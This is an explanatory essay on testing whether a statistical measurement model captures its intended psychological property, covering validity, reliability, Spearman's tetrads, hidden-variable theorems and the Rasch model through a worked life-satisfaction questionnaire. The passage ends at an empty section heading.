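# Testing whether a model captures a property: measurement, prediction and intervention

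## What does it mean for a model to capture a property?

A measurement model is a statistical model that links what researchers can observe, such as questionnaire answers, to a property they cannot observe, such as a person's life satisfaction. Psychologists use these models to score intelligence, self-esteem, depression and many other attributes. A model can fit the data well and still represent the wrong property, and checking whether it represents the right one requires some philosophy of science as well as statistics.

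For some properties, the problem hardly arises. Measuring means assigning numbers to things by rule, and *Teaching Software Metrology* (Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a child's height. The child stands straight and barefoot, and someone reads 85 cm off a tape. No such instrument exists for life satisfaction, so a psychologist has to ask questions, assume that the answers depend on satisfaction, and infer satisfaction from the answers.

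### One equation and four questions

A psychologist who wants to measure life satisfaction might ask a large group of adults how far they agree with four statements, on a scale from 1 to 7. Life satisfaction is the target property, and each answer is an indicator, an observed response that the psychologist takes as a sign of that property. Real questionnaires are similar. For example, the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Diener and colleagues published in 1985, has five such items, including "I am satisfied with my life".

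The usual model for data of this sort, as VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) set it out in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, has one equation for each item:

x_i = λ_i η + ε_i

Here x_i is a person's answer to item i. The psychologist first standardises the answers to each item by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that every item has mean 0 and variance 1.

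The Greek letter η (eta) stands for the latent variable, which is part of the model but has no values in the data set. It has no natural units, so statisticians usually give it a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

The loading, λ_i (lambda), is how strongly item i depends on η. If the loading is 0.9, people one standard deviation above average on η will, on average, score 0.9 standard deviations above the group's mean on item i.

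The error, ε_i (epsilon), includes everything else that affects the answer to that one item. *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences* (Bollen, 2002) splits it into a systematic part specific to the item, such as the effect of odd wording, and random error.

| Statement | Loading | Variance due to η | Variance due to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All in all, my life is going well | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
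| 2. I am content with how my life has turned out | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 3. My life has most of what I want from it | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 4. I would not swap my life for a very different one | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

This example follows the simplest version of the model, in which the errors are independent of η and of one another. Two items then have only η in common, and the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Items 1 and 2 correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The other five correlations are 0.63 (items 1 and 3), 0.54 (1 and 4), 0.56 (2 and 3), 0.48 (2 and 4) and 0.42 (3 and 4). The psychologist can't observe η, so she works out which loadings would produce the six correlations.

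The equation also makes the answers depend on η. Methodologists call such a model reflective. It does not suit every measure. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, give the example of socio-economic status, which researchers construct from income, education and neighbourhood. A raise in salary changes a person's status, and it would be odd to think that the status caused the raise. Models in which the property depends on its indicators are called formative. For life satisfaction, a reflective model is at least plausible, since being satisfied will tend to make people agree with the four statements.

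### Why nobody can compare the two directly

Bollen distinguishes life satisfaction, which is a property of people, from η, the variable that represents it in the model. Latent variables represent properties, he writes, "but they are not identical to these properties". Borsboom and colleagues also distinguish the symbol in the equation from the score that a psychologist computes, which is usually a weighted sum of the answers. Attaching the words "life satisfaction" to the symbol "requires an inferential step", they write, and researchers have to make that inference themselves because it doesn't follow from the mathematics or the data.

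This step can go wrong if people answer all four items according to their mood that afternoon. Mood is then a rival property, a different attribute that could produce much the same data as the target. If mood affects the four answers with strengths of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the six correlations will be exactly the same as before. The psychologist will estimate the same loadings and assign the same scores, but will wrongly label η as the target property.

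Mood does less harm when it affects only one item, because it then becomes part of that item's error. *Valid for What?* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) describes a similar case, an intelligence test whose scores depend on motivation, concentration and mood as well as intelligence. Researchers might treat those other causes as noise if they have reason to think these are uncorrelated with intelligence. But in the questionnaire, mood affects all four answers at once, so averaging over the items won't remove its effect.

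The psychologist can't compare each person's value of η with their actual life satisfaction, because she can observe neither. She can only estimate η, and she does so from the same answers whose meaning is in doubt. She uses the questionnaire because she has no direct measure of life satisfaction. She could compare her estimates with ratings by close friends or a longer questionnaire, but these are also indicators, and the same question arises about each of them.

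Psychologists once searched for a perfect measurement of intelligence that could serve as a standard, as the metre bar in Paris did for length. According to Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2003), in *Validity and Truth*, the search failed. Life satisfaction today also has no instrument accurate enough for researchers to treat a reading as the value itself, but this could change, as it did for temperature. Bollen notes that temperature could be considered a latent variable before accurate thermometers existed, whereas the error in a modern reading is small enough to ignore.

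A psychologist can test these equations only indirectly. One term in the equation for item 1 cannot be observed, so she cannot check that equation alone. Instead, she can check what the four equations together imply about the pattern of answers and how that pattern changes when circumstances change.

### The definition comes first

This evidence can bear on the target property only if someone has said what that property is. VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, finds that formal definitions are rare in research on psychological scales. He describes a practice in which researchers propose some items, run a factor analysis (the statistical procedure that estimates loadings) and expect the correlations to reveal what the concept means. He attributes this partly to the phrase "latent construct", which merges a concept with a variable. He separates the concept, the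 part of reality it refers to, the indicators, and the score that researchers form from the indicators.

Without a definition of the concept, a scale can easily include items that don't belong. One of VanderWeele's examples is "I've been pretty successful in life", from a well-known hope scale. Success may well go along with hope, so the item can load on the same factor as the others, but it is hard to see why agreeing with it amounts to being hopeful. He proposes that researchers write down the definition, derive the items from it, and state whether each item is necessary for the concept, sufficient for it or only an illustration.

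Statistics cannot determine what a property includes. One item of the Satisfaction with Life Scale reads "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". Should freedom from regret count as part of life satisfaction? VanderWeele and Vansteelandt call this "arguably a conceptual question", and they are right, because no correlation could settle what the scale's users intended "life satisfaction" to cover.

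For the invented questionnaire, let life satisfaction mean a person's own judgement of how their life is going overall, and let current mood mean how the person feels while filling in the form. If scores rise after good news that has no bearing on the rest of a person's life, that counts against the questionnaire. If the psychologist had left life satisfaction undefined, she could have replied that she had meant feeling good all along, and no result could have counted against the questionnaire. Ralph and colleagues make a complaint about software research that also depends on a definition. They say the stars that users give projects on the code-sharing site GitHub conflate quality with popularity, which is a valid objection only if quality means something other than popularity.

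Even when everyone agrees on how to define a property, using a single η in the equation assumes that one number is enough to describe it. VanderWeele thinks the reality behind psychological concepts almost always has several dimensions. He points out that researchers can also assess life satisfaction by domain (work, family, health, money), which gives a rather different questionnaire.

### Valid, validated, reliable

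Once the target is defined, we can ask whether the questionnaire measures it, a property traditionally called validity. Borsboom and colleagues define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if and only if it is true that scores on the test measure that attribute. Validation is the work of finding out whether a test is valid, just as verification is the work of finding out whether a claim is true. Larroulet Philippi compares validity to true belief and validation to justified belief. A questionnaire could be valid before anyone had gathered evidence that it was, and a psychologist could have decent evidence that a questionnaire measures its target when it in fact measures mood.

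Samuel Messick, whose 1989 account became the standard one in educational testing, instead defined validity as a judgement of how far evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on test scores. Larroulet Philippi argues persuasively that this is better understood as an account of validation. A judgement about evidence can be reasonable but mistaken, so there has to be something for it to be mistaken about.

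Even the definition by truth leaves open what "measures" means, because theories of measurement disagree about it. In fundamental measurement theory, numbers must preserve the observed relations between people. IQ scores don't, Borsboom and colleagues explain, since two people with different patterns of answers can get the same score. In classical test theory, a person's true score is the average they would get over endless repetitions of the test. If intelligence is defined as the true score on an IQ test, every IQ test is valid by definition, so the definition doesn't help in judging tests. In latent variable theory, which includes the one-factor equation, expected scores must rise with the attribute and, once the attribute is held fixed, depend systematically on nothing else. Borsboom and colleagues see no logical or empirical argument that forces a choice between these theories. Under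 latent variable theory, the questionnaire is valid if η is life satisfaction and invalid if η is mood.

Whether a measurement is valid may also depend on its purpose. Some of the seventeen questions on the Hamilton depression scale are about sleep. In Larroulet Philippi's view, a researcher could, under certain conditions, use the scale to compare rates of depression in two regions. It would be a poor test of a new drug, because a pill that only helped people sleep could appear to treat depression. He concludes that every account of validity must consider what the measurement is for, including the causal account by Borsboom's group, on which a test is valid if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

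Reliability is the separate, more modest requirement that a procedure give consistent results. Ralph and colleagues describe a heart-rate monitor that always reads 10 beats per minute too low, so its readings are consistent but wrong. For a questionnaire that follows the one-factor model, Bollen gives a formula for the reliability of the total score, namely the share of its variance that comes from η. The four loadings add up to 3.0, which squared is 9, and the four error variances add up to 1.7, so the reliability is 9 / (9 + 1.7), or about 0.84.

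A reliability of 0.84 is respectable, but it would be the same whatever property η is. Suppose η is a blend, 0.6 times life satisfaction plus 0.8 times mood, where the two are independent and each has variance 1. The variance of η is still 1 (0.36 + 0.64), so the loadings, the correlations and the reliability don't change. But the total score correlates with life satisfaction at only about 0.55, compared with 0.92 if η were life satisfaction alone. Adding questions doesn't solve this. Forty items with the same mix of loadings would raise the reliability to 0.98, but they would only measure the same blend more precisely.

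Repeating the questionnaire a month later would be more informative, since moods pass and a person's view of their whole life should change more slowly. But this can rule out only rival explanations that fluctuate. A lasting habit of agreeing with cheerful statements would also produce similar scores both times.

### Four tests

Four kinds of test can serve as evidence in validation. Their sequence here is reconstructed from several literatures and does not come from any single author. For the questionnaire, the tests are as follows.

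1. Factorisation: among people with the same value of η, knowing someone's answer to item 1 should be of no help in guessing that person's answer to item 2.
2. In-sample fit: the correlations that follow from the estimated loadings, such as 0.72 for items 1 and 2, should match the correlations among the people whose answers the psychologist used to estimate them.
3. Held-out prediction: with the loadings now fixed, the psychologist should be able to predict answers that played no part in the estimation, for instance item 4 from items 1 to 3 in a new group of adults.
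4. Interventional check: the psychologist changes something and compares the result with what the model implies. If a cheerful film lifts people's mood and leaves their judgement of their lives alone, the answers should stay put if η is life satisfaction, and should rise in the proportions 9 : 8 : 7 : 6 if η is mood.

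## Why put the tests in an order?

There are three reasons to list one test before another. The first is that the psychologist can't interpret the later result unless the earlier test came out well. The second is that the later test rules out rival explanations that the earlier one didn't. The third is that the earlier test takes less work, since she already has the answers to her questionnaire, whereas an experiment with films needs new volunteers. For most pairs of tests, only the second and third reasons hold, although the word "steps" suggests the first.

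### How the tests depend on one another

Factorisation and in-sample fit are the most closely tied. The psychologist assumes factorisation when she multiplies loadings to get the correlations she compares with her data. She can't check it beforehand, because she can't pick out people with the same value of η, so a poor fit is often her first sign that factorisation has failed.

Held-out prediction requires neither. Suppose items 3 and 4 correlate at 0.60 instead of 0.42, because both prompt people to compare their life with one they might have had, and the other five correlations stay the same. No set of four loadings can now reproduce all six correlations. The psychologist could still ignore η and use ordinary regression to find the weighting of items 1 to 3 that best predicts item 4. The best weighting accounts for about 32% of the variance in item 4 with the original correlations and about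 41% with the new ones. In large samples, she can expect similar accuracy in a new group of similar people. The extra link between items 3 and 4 therefore breaks factorisation but makes item 4 easier to predict. A predictor like this is a black box, meaning that it can be accurate without representing whatever produces the answers.

The textbook chapter *Validity* describes how psychologists built the first Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a famous personality test. They selected items only for distinguishing clinical groups from control groups. The ten clinical scales originally had numbers, and labels such as "Paranoia" came later. An item could distinguish the groups for any reason, so a scale could sort people accurately before anyone had worked out what it measured.

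The psychologist has to estimate a model before she can predict anything with it, but the model needn't fit well. Held-out prediction adds a way to exclude models that match chance features of the first group's answers, because they will do worse in a second group.

An experiment doesn't require earlier success at prediction either. On the first day of the project, the psychologist could show a cheerful film to a random half of her volunteers and see whether it changes their answers at all. She needs estimated loadings only to test whether the answers rise in the proportions 9 : 8 : 7 : 6.

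However, the experiment can expose a correlation that holds for the wrong reason. *Evaluating Test Validity* (Shepard, 1993) repeats an example from the personnel psychologist Guion: arm length correlated with packing speed on an assembly line because of how far people sat from their materials. Arm length could keep predicting speed in new groups as long as the chairs stayed where they were, but moving the chairs would reveal that the correlation depended on the seating.

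Even so, a later test doesn't exclude everything an earlier one does. A film experiment might rule out mood but give very little evidence about whether items 3 and 4 share something besides η. For each test, the table gives one example of what it excludes and one of what it doesn't exclude.

| Test | Question | What it presupposes | A rival explanation it excludes | A rival explanation that survives |
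|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorisation | Among people with the same η, are the answers independent? | A defined target and items that suit it | Items 3 and 4 go together partly because both prompt a comparison with another life | Mood drives all four answers |
| In-sample fit | Do the estimated loadings reproduce the six correlations? | Factorisation, as an assumption of the model | All four items depend equally on η | The loadings match chance features of this group |
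| Held-out prediction | Does the fixed model predict answers it has not yet met? | An estimated model and new data, but not factorisation | The loadings match chance features of the first group | Mood drives the answers in the new group too |
| Interventional check | Do the answers change as the model implies? | A film that lifts mood and leaves people's judgement of their lives alone | η is mood, if mood rises and the answers stay put | A lasting habit of agreeing with cheerful statements |

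It therefore makes sense to work through the rows in order, from the tests that take the least effort to those that take the most, but the psychologist doesn't logically have to. If mood is her main worry, she has good reason to run the film experiment early. Theorists also disagree about whether a later success can count as evidence for an earlier step, which is a separate question from where to begin.

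### Components, inferences and aspects

Validity theorists have proposed several orderings of their own. Shepard explains that the first American test standards, published in 1954, listed four types of validity, each suited to a different aim of testing. For instance, a test that described how someone performed on a set of tasks needed content validity, and a test that forecast performance needed predictive validity. A 1966 revision reduced the four types to three, and different camps of psychologists each came to treat one type as sufficient for their own tests.

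Loevinger (1957) instead divided construct validity into three components that every test needs. The substantive component is whether the content of the items covers the property. The structural component is whether the items relate to one another as the same behaviours do outside the test. The external component is how scores relate to other measures and to behaviour. Factorisation and in-sample fit belong to the structural component, and the film experiment fits best under the external one. Held-out prediction can fall under either, depending on whether the psychologist predicts answers to her own items or something outside the questionnaire.

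Later writers put the components in order. Simms (2008) describes three phases of scale development: defining the construct and writing items, selecting items and checking their structure, and comparing the scale with other measures and outside criteria. The second phase presupposes the first, because a factor analysis can only find patterns in the items that someone chose to include. Researchers often skip the first phase anyway. *Construct Diversity in Measures of Helicopter Parenting in Emerging Adulthood* (2026) reviews scales for over-involved parenting and finds that most of the studies went straight to factor loadings. High loadings may show that the items belong together, but not that they cover what the researchers meant by helicopter parenting.

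*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) takes its order from the reasoning people do when they use a score. Kane calls this reasoning an interpretive argument, a chain or network of inferences from the score to a conclusion or decision. Validating an interpretation means checking whether that argument is plausible. *Validation of educational assessments* tabulates a version of the argument that begins with scoring, which assumes that the score captures the key aspects of what someone did.

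Kane's example is an algebra test that a college uses to place new students in either calculus or a remedial course. John gets 60. If staff report this score without the date, room or marker, they are generalising, because they assume that another occasion or marker would have served equally well. If they conclude that he can use algebra in a calculus course, they are extrapolating from a test that may consist of separate multiple-choice questions. If they send him to the remedial course, they are making a decision, which assumes, among other things, that the course will improve his chances in calculus and that students who passed would gain little from the remedial course.

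Each inference here uses the conclusion of the one before. If John's 60 depends on who marked the paper, staff can't infer much about how he will cope with calculus. But Kane recommends concentrating on the most doubtful assumptions, not checking the inferences in that order. He also warns against picking an "easy" kind of evidence and treating it as the whole answer. For the algebra test, the most doubtful assumption might well be that the remedial course works, and analysing the test scores would not settle that.

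Messick did without stages altogether. In the 1995 version of his account, Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as one overall judgement and distinguishes six aspects of it:

- content: whether the tasks or questions are relevant to the property and represent all its important parts;
- substantive: whether people actually go through the mental processes that the theory supposes, such as thinking about their life as a whole before they answer;
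- structural: whether the way of combining answers into a score matches the structure of the property;
- generalisability: whether the interpretation holds across groups, settings and tasks;
- external: whether scores correlate strongly and weakly with other measures where the theory says they should;
- consequential: what follows, for good or ill, when people interpret and use the scores.

On this view, no single form of evidence is compulsory. If a study of how well scores predict job performance would have too few participants, researchers can rely more on other evidence, provided they can defend the omission. Messick does, however, require convergent evidence, meaning that measures of the same property agree, and discriminant evidence, meaning that the scores are distinct from measures of other properties. Whichever test they leave out, researchers must still examine plausible rival explanations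 of the scores.

Messick also ranks kinds of evidence by how much they reveal. He writes that studies of how scores vary over time, between groups and under experimental treatment are "probably even more illuminating" than the usual correlations among items and between tests. He ranks direct study of how people arrive at their answers higher still. He sets no fixed sequence, but for choosing what to investigate first, he cites criteria from the psychologist Lee Cronbach that include how uncertain the matter is, how much a study would reveal and what it would cost.

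Shepard accepts the substance of Messick's account but objects to how he arranges it. Messick starts with the meaning of scores, then adds relevance, values and social consequences. Shepard complains that typical investigations organised this way "never get to consequences". She would start by asking what a testing practice claims to do.

Her example is the school readiness test, which some American schools used to decide which children should wait a year before regular kindergarten. To justify that decision, the schools needed to know whether low-scoring children did better after an extra year than they would have without it. A correlation between scores and later performance doesn't show this. Comparative studies had found no academic benefit from the extra year and some emotional harm, but people had not treated those studies as evidence about the test's validity. The example is a strong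 argument against leaving the most important question until last.

### A protocol that puts reliability first

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed prerequisite and a looser set of further checks for research on text. It deals with studies that measure social concepts such as novelty or bias using embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text. A researcher might use the distance between two documents' embeddings to measure how novel one is compared with the other. But the distance may also reflect a change of topic, style or length, which are rival properties here, as mood is for the questionnaire.

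Their protocol has three phases. In the first, researchers define the concept, list its facets and the rival properties, and collect documents that clearly have the property, clearly lack it or are borderline. They run their measure on these documents, and independent experts judge whether the ranking is plausible and what seems to drive it. If the experts systematically disagree with the ranking, the researchers revise the measure before any statistical validation.

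In the second phase, design, researchers can strip irrelevant material or names from the text, remove information about topic or authorship from the embedding, or change the scoring rule. Li and colleagues suggest changing the scoring rule by having a language model rewrite each document to keep its topic but lose the property of interest, then subtracting the rewritten version's score from the original's. This should cancel much of the topic's effect on the score.

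In the third phase, researchers report up to five kinds of evidence. Reliability comes first, as a "prerequisite". To test it, they make small, defensible changes, such as swapping one embedding model for a similar one, and check that the scores barely change. They must also show that the measure is distinct from the rival properties and adds information beyond them. Where feasible, they compare it with an independent measure of the same concept and test whether it predicts outside outcomes. Checking that it separates the first phase's clear cases is optional.

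Li and colleagues treat reliability as a prerequisite because, if small changes alter the scores, any later finding depends on which version a researcher happened to use. Random error also limits later tests. The life satisfaction questionnaire has a reliability of 0.84, so if its errors are unrelated to an outside measure, its correlation with that measure can't exceed about 0.92, the square root of 0.84. At a reliability of 0.25, the ceiling would be 0.5, but a large study could still detect a correlation below it. How much reliability later tests need is therefore a matter of degree, and any cut-off is a convention.

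Li and colleagues tried two of the checks on GoEmotions, a collection of short comments that people had labelled with emotions, but did not carry out the whole protocol on a new data set. They built eight versions of a gratitude score and ran them on 2,000 comments. Agreement between single versions was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, above the 0.75 that researchers often call good. Yet features of length, style and topic accounted for 78% of the variance in a gratitude score, nearly all of it through topic. They take this as a sign that the score is entangled with rival properties.

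That reading is doubtful. The topic features came from the words in the comments, and the top-scoring comments included "Thanks!!" and "Thank you!", so the features probably picked up the words people use to express gratitude. The supposedly irrelevant features alone ranked a grateful comment above another comment about 97% of the time, and adding the gratitude score raised this only to 98%. The check can't separate gratitude from topic unless researchers first decide which words belong to which. That decision is part of the first phase, so in this case the later test depends on the earlier one.

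Li and colleagues also examined 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose measures of social concepts in text. They judged that 11 gave rigorous evidence that their measure was reliable, one gave rigorous evidence that its measure predicted an outside outcome, and none showed that its measure was distinct from rival properties. The exact counts are uncertain because Li and colleagues leave coding by independent raters to future work, but the gap is wide. In 1990, Kane reported an explanation for this imbalance from the measurement specialists Feldt and Brennan, who said that researchers can study reliability with rigorous mathematics and the test data alone, whereas validity also requires judgement.

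## What does it show if one hidden variable explains why the indicators go together?

Like reliability, factorisation is something the psychologist can study with nothing but her questionnaire data. In symbols, the requirement that the answers be independent among people with the same η is:

P(x_1, ..., x_n | η) = ∏ P(x_i | η)

The left side is the probability of a whole set of answers among people with a given value of η. The right side is the product (∏) of the probabilities of the separate answers. Suppose that at one value of η, 70% of people agree with item 1 and 60% agree with item 2. If the equation holds, 42% of them agree with both. If 55% do, something besides η links the two items.

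When fever and headaches go together, doctors look for a disease that produces both. Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, use this example to illustrate what they call the common cause criterion. They regard meeting the criterion as a milestone in the search for causes, not the end of it, and one of their theorems explains why.

### Spearman's tetrads

The psychologist has to test factorisation through its effect on the correlations. To see why each correlation is a product of two loadings, she multiplies the equations for two items, i and j:

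x_i x_j = λ_i λ_j η² + λ_i η ε_j + λ_j η ε_i + ε_i ε_j

She then averages each term over the group. The average of η² is its variance, 1, and the three terms that contain errors average 0. Since the answers are standardised, the average of x_i x_j is the correlation between the items, so

r_ij = λ_i λ_j

Charles Spearman, the English psychologist who founded factor analysis in 1904, noticed what this implies for any four items. Multiply the correlation between items 1 and 2 by the correlation between items 3 and 4, and the result is the product of all four loadings. The same is true for the other two ways of dividing the items into pairs:

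- r12 × r34 = 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024
- r13 × r24 = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024
- r14 × r23 = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

The difference between any two of these products is a tetrad difference, and under the one-factor model all tetrad differences are zero. The psychologist can check this without estimating any loadings.

Now suppose items 3 and 4 correlate at 0.60, as they did when both prompted people to compare their life with another one. The first product rises to 0.432 and the other two stay at 0.3024, so the one-factor model fails. But the tetrads don't show which pair of items is responsible. All six correlations could come from the original loadings plus an extra link between items 3 and 4, or from loadings of about 0.75, 0.67, 0.84 and 0.72 plus an extra link between items 1 and 2. The psychologist has to read the items to choose between these explanations.

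In real data the products never match exactly, because correlations in a sample differ a little from those in the population. *The Abilities of Man* (Spearman, 1927) therefore includes an appendix on the probable error of a tetrad difference. Today researchers more often use fit indices, each of which summarises the misfit of a whole model in one number.

Spearman applied his test to schoolchildren's grades, found that the tetrad differences were close to zero, and concluded that a single general intelligence must exist. Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, calls this inference fallacious. A single common factor implies that the tetrad differences are zero, but the reverse doesn't follow.

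Shalizi adds that the equations failed when music was one of the grades, and that Spearman responded by arguing that musical ability did not depend on general intelligence. That may have been true, but a researcher can respond the same way whenever a test fails. If the psychologist dropped item 4 because its tetrads didn't vanish, she would have three items, with three correlations and three loadings to match them, and no tetrad left to test.

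Larger sets of intelligence tests later produced departures from the one-factor model that were too big to blame on sampling. Spearman's followers, and then Louis Thurstone more systematically, added factors. With several factors, the correlation between two tests is found by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding up the products, so the tetrads no longer have to vanish. The tests are still independent of one another once all the factors are fixed, so researchers kept factorisation and gave up the claim that one variable was enough.

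Tetrads can also help researchers decide whether indicators are causes or effects of a latent variable. If income and education determine socio-economic status, as in a formative model, their correlations need not fit Spearman's pattern. Bollen and Ting (2000) base a test on this difference in *A Tetrad Test for Causal Indicators*. A failed tetrad can therefore be informative even when it doesn't establish what the variable is.

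### A hidden variable that always exists

If the psychologist can use any kind of variable, finding one that makes the answers independent would matter very little, because she can always construct one.

Suppose she records each answer only as "agree" or "disagree", so that four items have 16 possible patterns of answers. She numbers the patterns from 1 to 16 and assigns each person the number of their pattern. For example, everyone with number 7 agreed with items 1 and 2 and disagreed with items 3 and 4. Within that group, someone's answer to item 1 doesn't help predict their answer to item 2, because everyone in the group gave the same four answers. Every probability on the right side of the factorisation equation is 1 or 0, and the equation holds exactly.

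Suppes and Zanotti prove that, for any finite number of two-valued variables, a hidden variable that makes them conditionally independent exists if and only if they have a joint probability distribution. A joint distribution is a single consistent set of probabilities for all combinations of the variables' values. Suppes, de Barros and Oas (2018), in *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples*, state the theorem for variables with more values too, including continuous ones, so it also applies to indicators scored on a seven-point scale.

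Requiring a joint distribution does exclude some cases. Suppose three yes-or-no questions each get equal numbers of both answers, and every pair of questions correlates at −0.5. No group of people could produce these correlations by answering all three questions. At least two of each person's three answers must match. If each matching pair scores +1 and each differing pair scores −1, a person's total is either 3 or −1. The average total therefore can't be lower than −1, but three correlations of −0.5 would require −1.5.

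In quantum physics, researchers can't measure certain quantities together, and sometimes no joint distribution fits the correlations between pairs of them. The theorem then rules out a hidden variable, which is an important finding. In the questionnaire, everybody answers all four items, so the observed frequencies form a joint distribution and the theorem guarantees a hidden variable.

Suppes and Zanotti stress that the variable in their proof is artificial, which severely limits its scientific interest. The pattern number only relabels the answers, so it can't explain why people who think their life is going well also tend to be content with their past.

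### Where the content comes from

A psychologist who claims that one variable explains her data must mean a variable that meets further restrictions. *Progress in Characterizing Strictly Unidimensional IRT Representations*, a 1990 report by the statistician Brian Junker, identifies the restrictions that matter for two-valued answers. Besides factorisation, the usual models require far fewer latent variables than items, and monotonicity, meaning that the chance of agreeing with an item never falls as the latent variable rises. If researchers completely drop any one of these three requirements, models that meet the other two can fit any possible data.

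Junker demonstrates this with a construction for each case.

- **Without monotonicity:** write 1 for "agree" and 0 for "disagree", and read a person's answers as a binary fraction. Someone who answers agree, disagree, agree, agree gets 0.1011, which is 11/16. This is a single number, and it makes the answers independent. But as it climbs in steps of 1/16, the chance of agreeing with item 4 jumps back and forth between 0 and 1.
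- **Without a limit on the number of variables:** introduce four latent variables and let each one record the answer to one item. Each chance of agreement now rises with its own variable, but there are as many variables as answers.
- **Without factorisation:** let the latent variable be 1 for people who agree with everything and 0 for everyone else. There is one variable and the chance of agreement rises with it, but it leaves nearly all the differences between people unexplained.

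A working psychologist wouldn't want to use any of these. They matter because they show that the empirical claim rests on the requirements in combination, and each requirement needs its own defence. The tetrad conditions, for instance, follow from factorisation combined with a single hidden variable that is linearly related to the items.

Even a mild restriction can make a hidden-variable explanation testable. Suppes and colleagues consider two interchangeable agree-or-disagree items, meaning that agreeing with only the first is as common as agreeing with only the second. If the hidden variable must also affect both items identically, it exists only when their correlation is zero or positive. Without that restriction, some hidden variable would exist for a negative correlation too.

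*Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models* (Holland and Rosenbaum, 1986) derives a stronger consequence for models with one latent variable that satisfy factorisation and monotonicity. Within any group of people defined by their answers to some of the items, the remaining items must not correlate negatively. For example, among people who disagreed with item 4, those who agreed with item 1 should be at least as likely as the others to agree with item 2. If they are less likely, no such model can be right, whatever the shape of its curves.

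Checking only that all the correlations are positive is a much weaker test. If two items about work depended on one variable and two items about family depended on another, every pair of items would still correlate positively as long as the two variables were positively related.

There is also a limit to what four items can establish. Junker points out that a finite set of items generally doesn't constrain the latent variable enough to guarantee a particular form. He obtains his nearly complete list of testable conditions only by assuming that the test continues forever with items of the same kind.

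### Separating people from items

One model for two-valued answers makes unusually strong demands. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published it in 1960, and it gives each person a value η and each item a difficulty b:

log odds of agreeing = η − b_i

The odds are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of disagreeing, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. Suppose the psychologist rewrites her items to suit this model, and the table shows the percentage who agree in each of three groups. For simplicity, everyone in a group has the same η.

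| Group | Item 4 | Item 3 | Item 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low η | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Middle η | 31% | 50% | 73% |
| High η | 57% | 75% | 89% |

The odds of agreeing are four times as high in the middle group as in the low group on every item, allowing for rounding. The odds of agreeing with item 3 are 2.25 times the odds for item 4 in every group. The psychologist can therefore use any item to compare people and any group to compare items.

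Because of this separation, the psychologist can test the Rasch model without knowing η. Among the people who agreed with exactly one of items 3 and 4, about 69% chose item 3 in all three groups. If she divided her volunteers by age, or by their answer to item 1, the figure should still be 69%, and if it changes, the Rasch model is wrong.

The original questionnaire would fail this test because its loadings run from 0.9 to 0.6, so item 1 separates satisfied from dissatisfied people more sharply than item 4 does. The Rasch model doesn't allow such differences between items, although the factorisation equation does. According to Junker, the Rasch model's special structure also makes it possible in principle to decide from a fixed set of items whether the model holds, which doesn't appear to be possible for other models.

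*Local Independence and Latent Class Analysis* contrasts the Rasch model with latent class analysis, in which researchers divide people into classes and look for independence within each class. The Rasch model has a term for each person, so people in the same class can be at different points on one continuum, and independence holds for each person separately.

The data don't show that the model describes something going on inside a person. In the middle group, 50% agree with item 3. Each member might agree half the time, or half of them might always agree and the other half never. Borsboom and colleagues explain that both interpretations lead to the same proportions. Choosing between them requires an assumption that researchers can't test, because they would have to ask the same person repeatedly and erase the memory of earlier answers each time.

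### Can order alone reveal a quantity?

The Rasch model treats η as a quantity, so that one difference between people can be twice as large as another. People can verify this for length by laying rods end to end, but they cannot do the same with satisfaction. In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published a substitute method, the theory of additive conjoint measurement. They showed that if two factors jointly affect an outcome, the order of the outcomes can be enough to establish that the factors combine by addition.

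The order has to satisfy cancellation conditions. One of these, single cancellation, requires the groups to come in the same order on every item and the items to come in the same order in every group. The table meets this condition because the percentages rise along each row and down each column.

Double cancellation compares steps between groups with steps between items:

1. The middle group agrees with item 4 more often than the low group agrees with item 3 (31% against 20%). So moving from the low to the middle group makes more difference than moving from item 4 to item 3.
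2. The high group agrees with item 3 more often than the middle group agrees with item 1 (75% against 73%). So moving from the middle to the high group makes more difference than moving from item 3 to item 1.
3. If groups and items combine by addition, both moves between groups must together outweigh both moves between items. The high group should therefore agree with item 4 more often than the low group agrees with item 1.

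The table passes again, because 57% is higher than 40%. If the 57% had been 38%, the percentages would still rise along every row and down every column, but this last comparison would fail. There would then be no way to give each group and each item a number so that the sums of the two had the same order as the percentages.

Theorists disagree about what passing the test would show. The psychologist Joel Michell has argued for decades that psychologists assume their attributes are quantities without testing the assumption, and he regards cancellation conditions as the right sort of test. Some supporters of the Rasch model reply that fitting the model already tests the assumption, because the model's probabilities automatically satisfy the conditions. They conclude that if the model fits, the attribute is a quantity.

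Michell objects that this makes the quantity depend on error. If people's answers became perfectly consistent, everyone would agree with all the items below their own level and none above it. The table would then contain only 0% and 100%, and the psychologist could put people in order but could not say how far apart they were. It would be strange if improving the measurement destroyed the evidence for a quantity. Borsboom and Mellenbergh defend the models by arguing that a quantitative latent variable is part of the hypothesis, and that data can count against the hypothesis as a whole.

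Both sides have a point, but a small table is weak evidence either way. Nine different percentages can be arranged in a three-by-three table in 42 ways so that they rise along every row and down every column, and 36 of these arrangements satisfy double cancellation. If all 42 were equally likely, a table with the right order across and down would pass six times out of seven. Larger tables are a stricter test, but sampling error then makes it harder to tell a real violation from an accidental one. Items that recorded mood could also pass, because the conditions concern the form of the latent variable and not its identity.

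### Bonds

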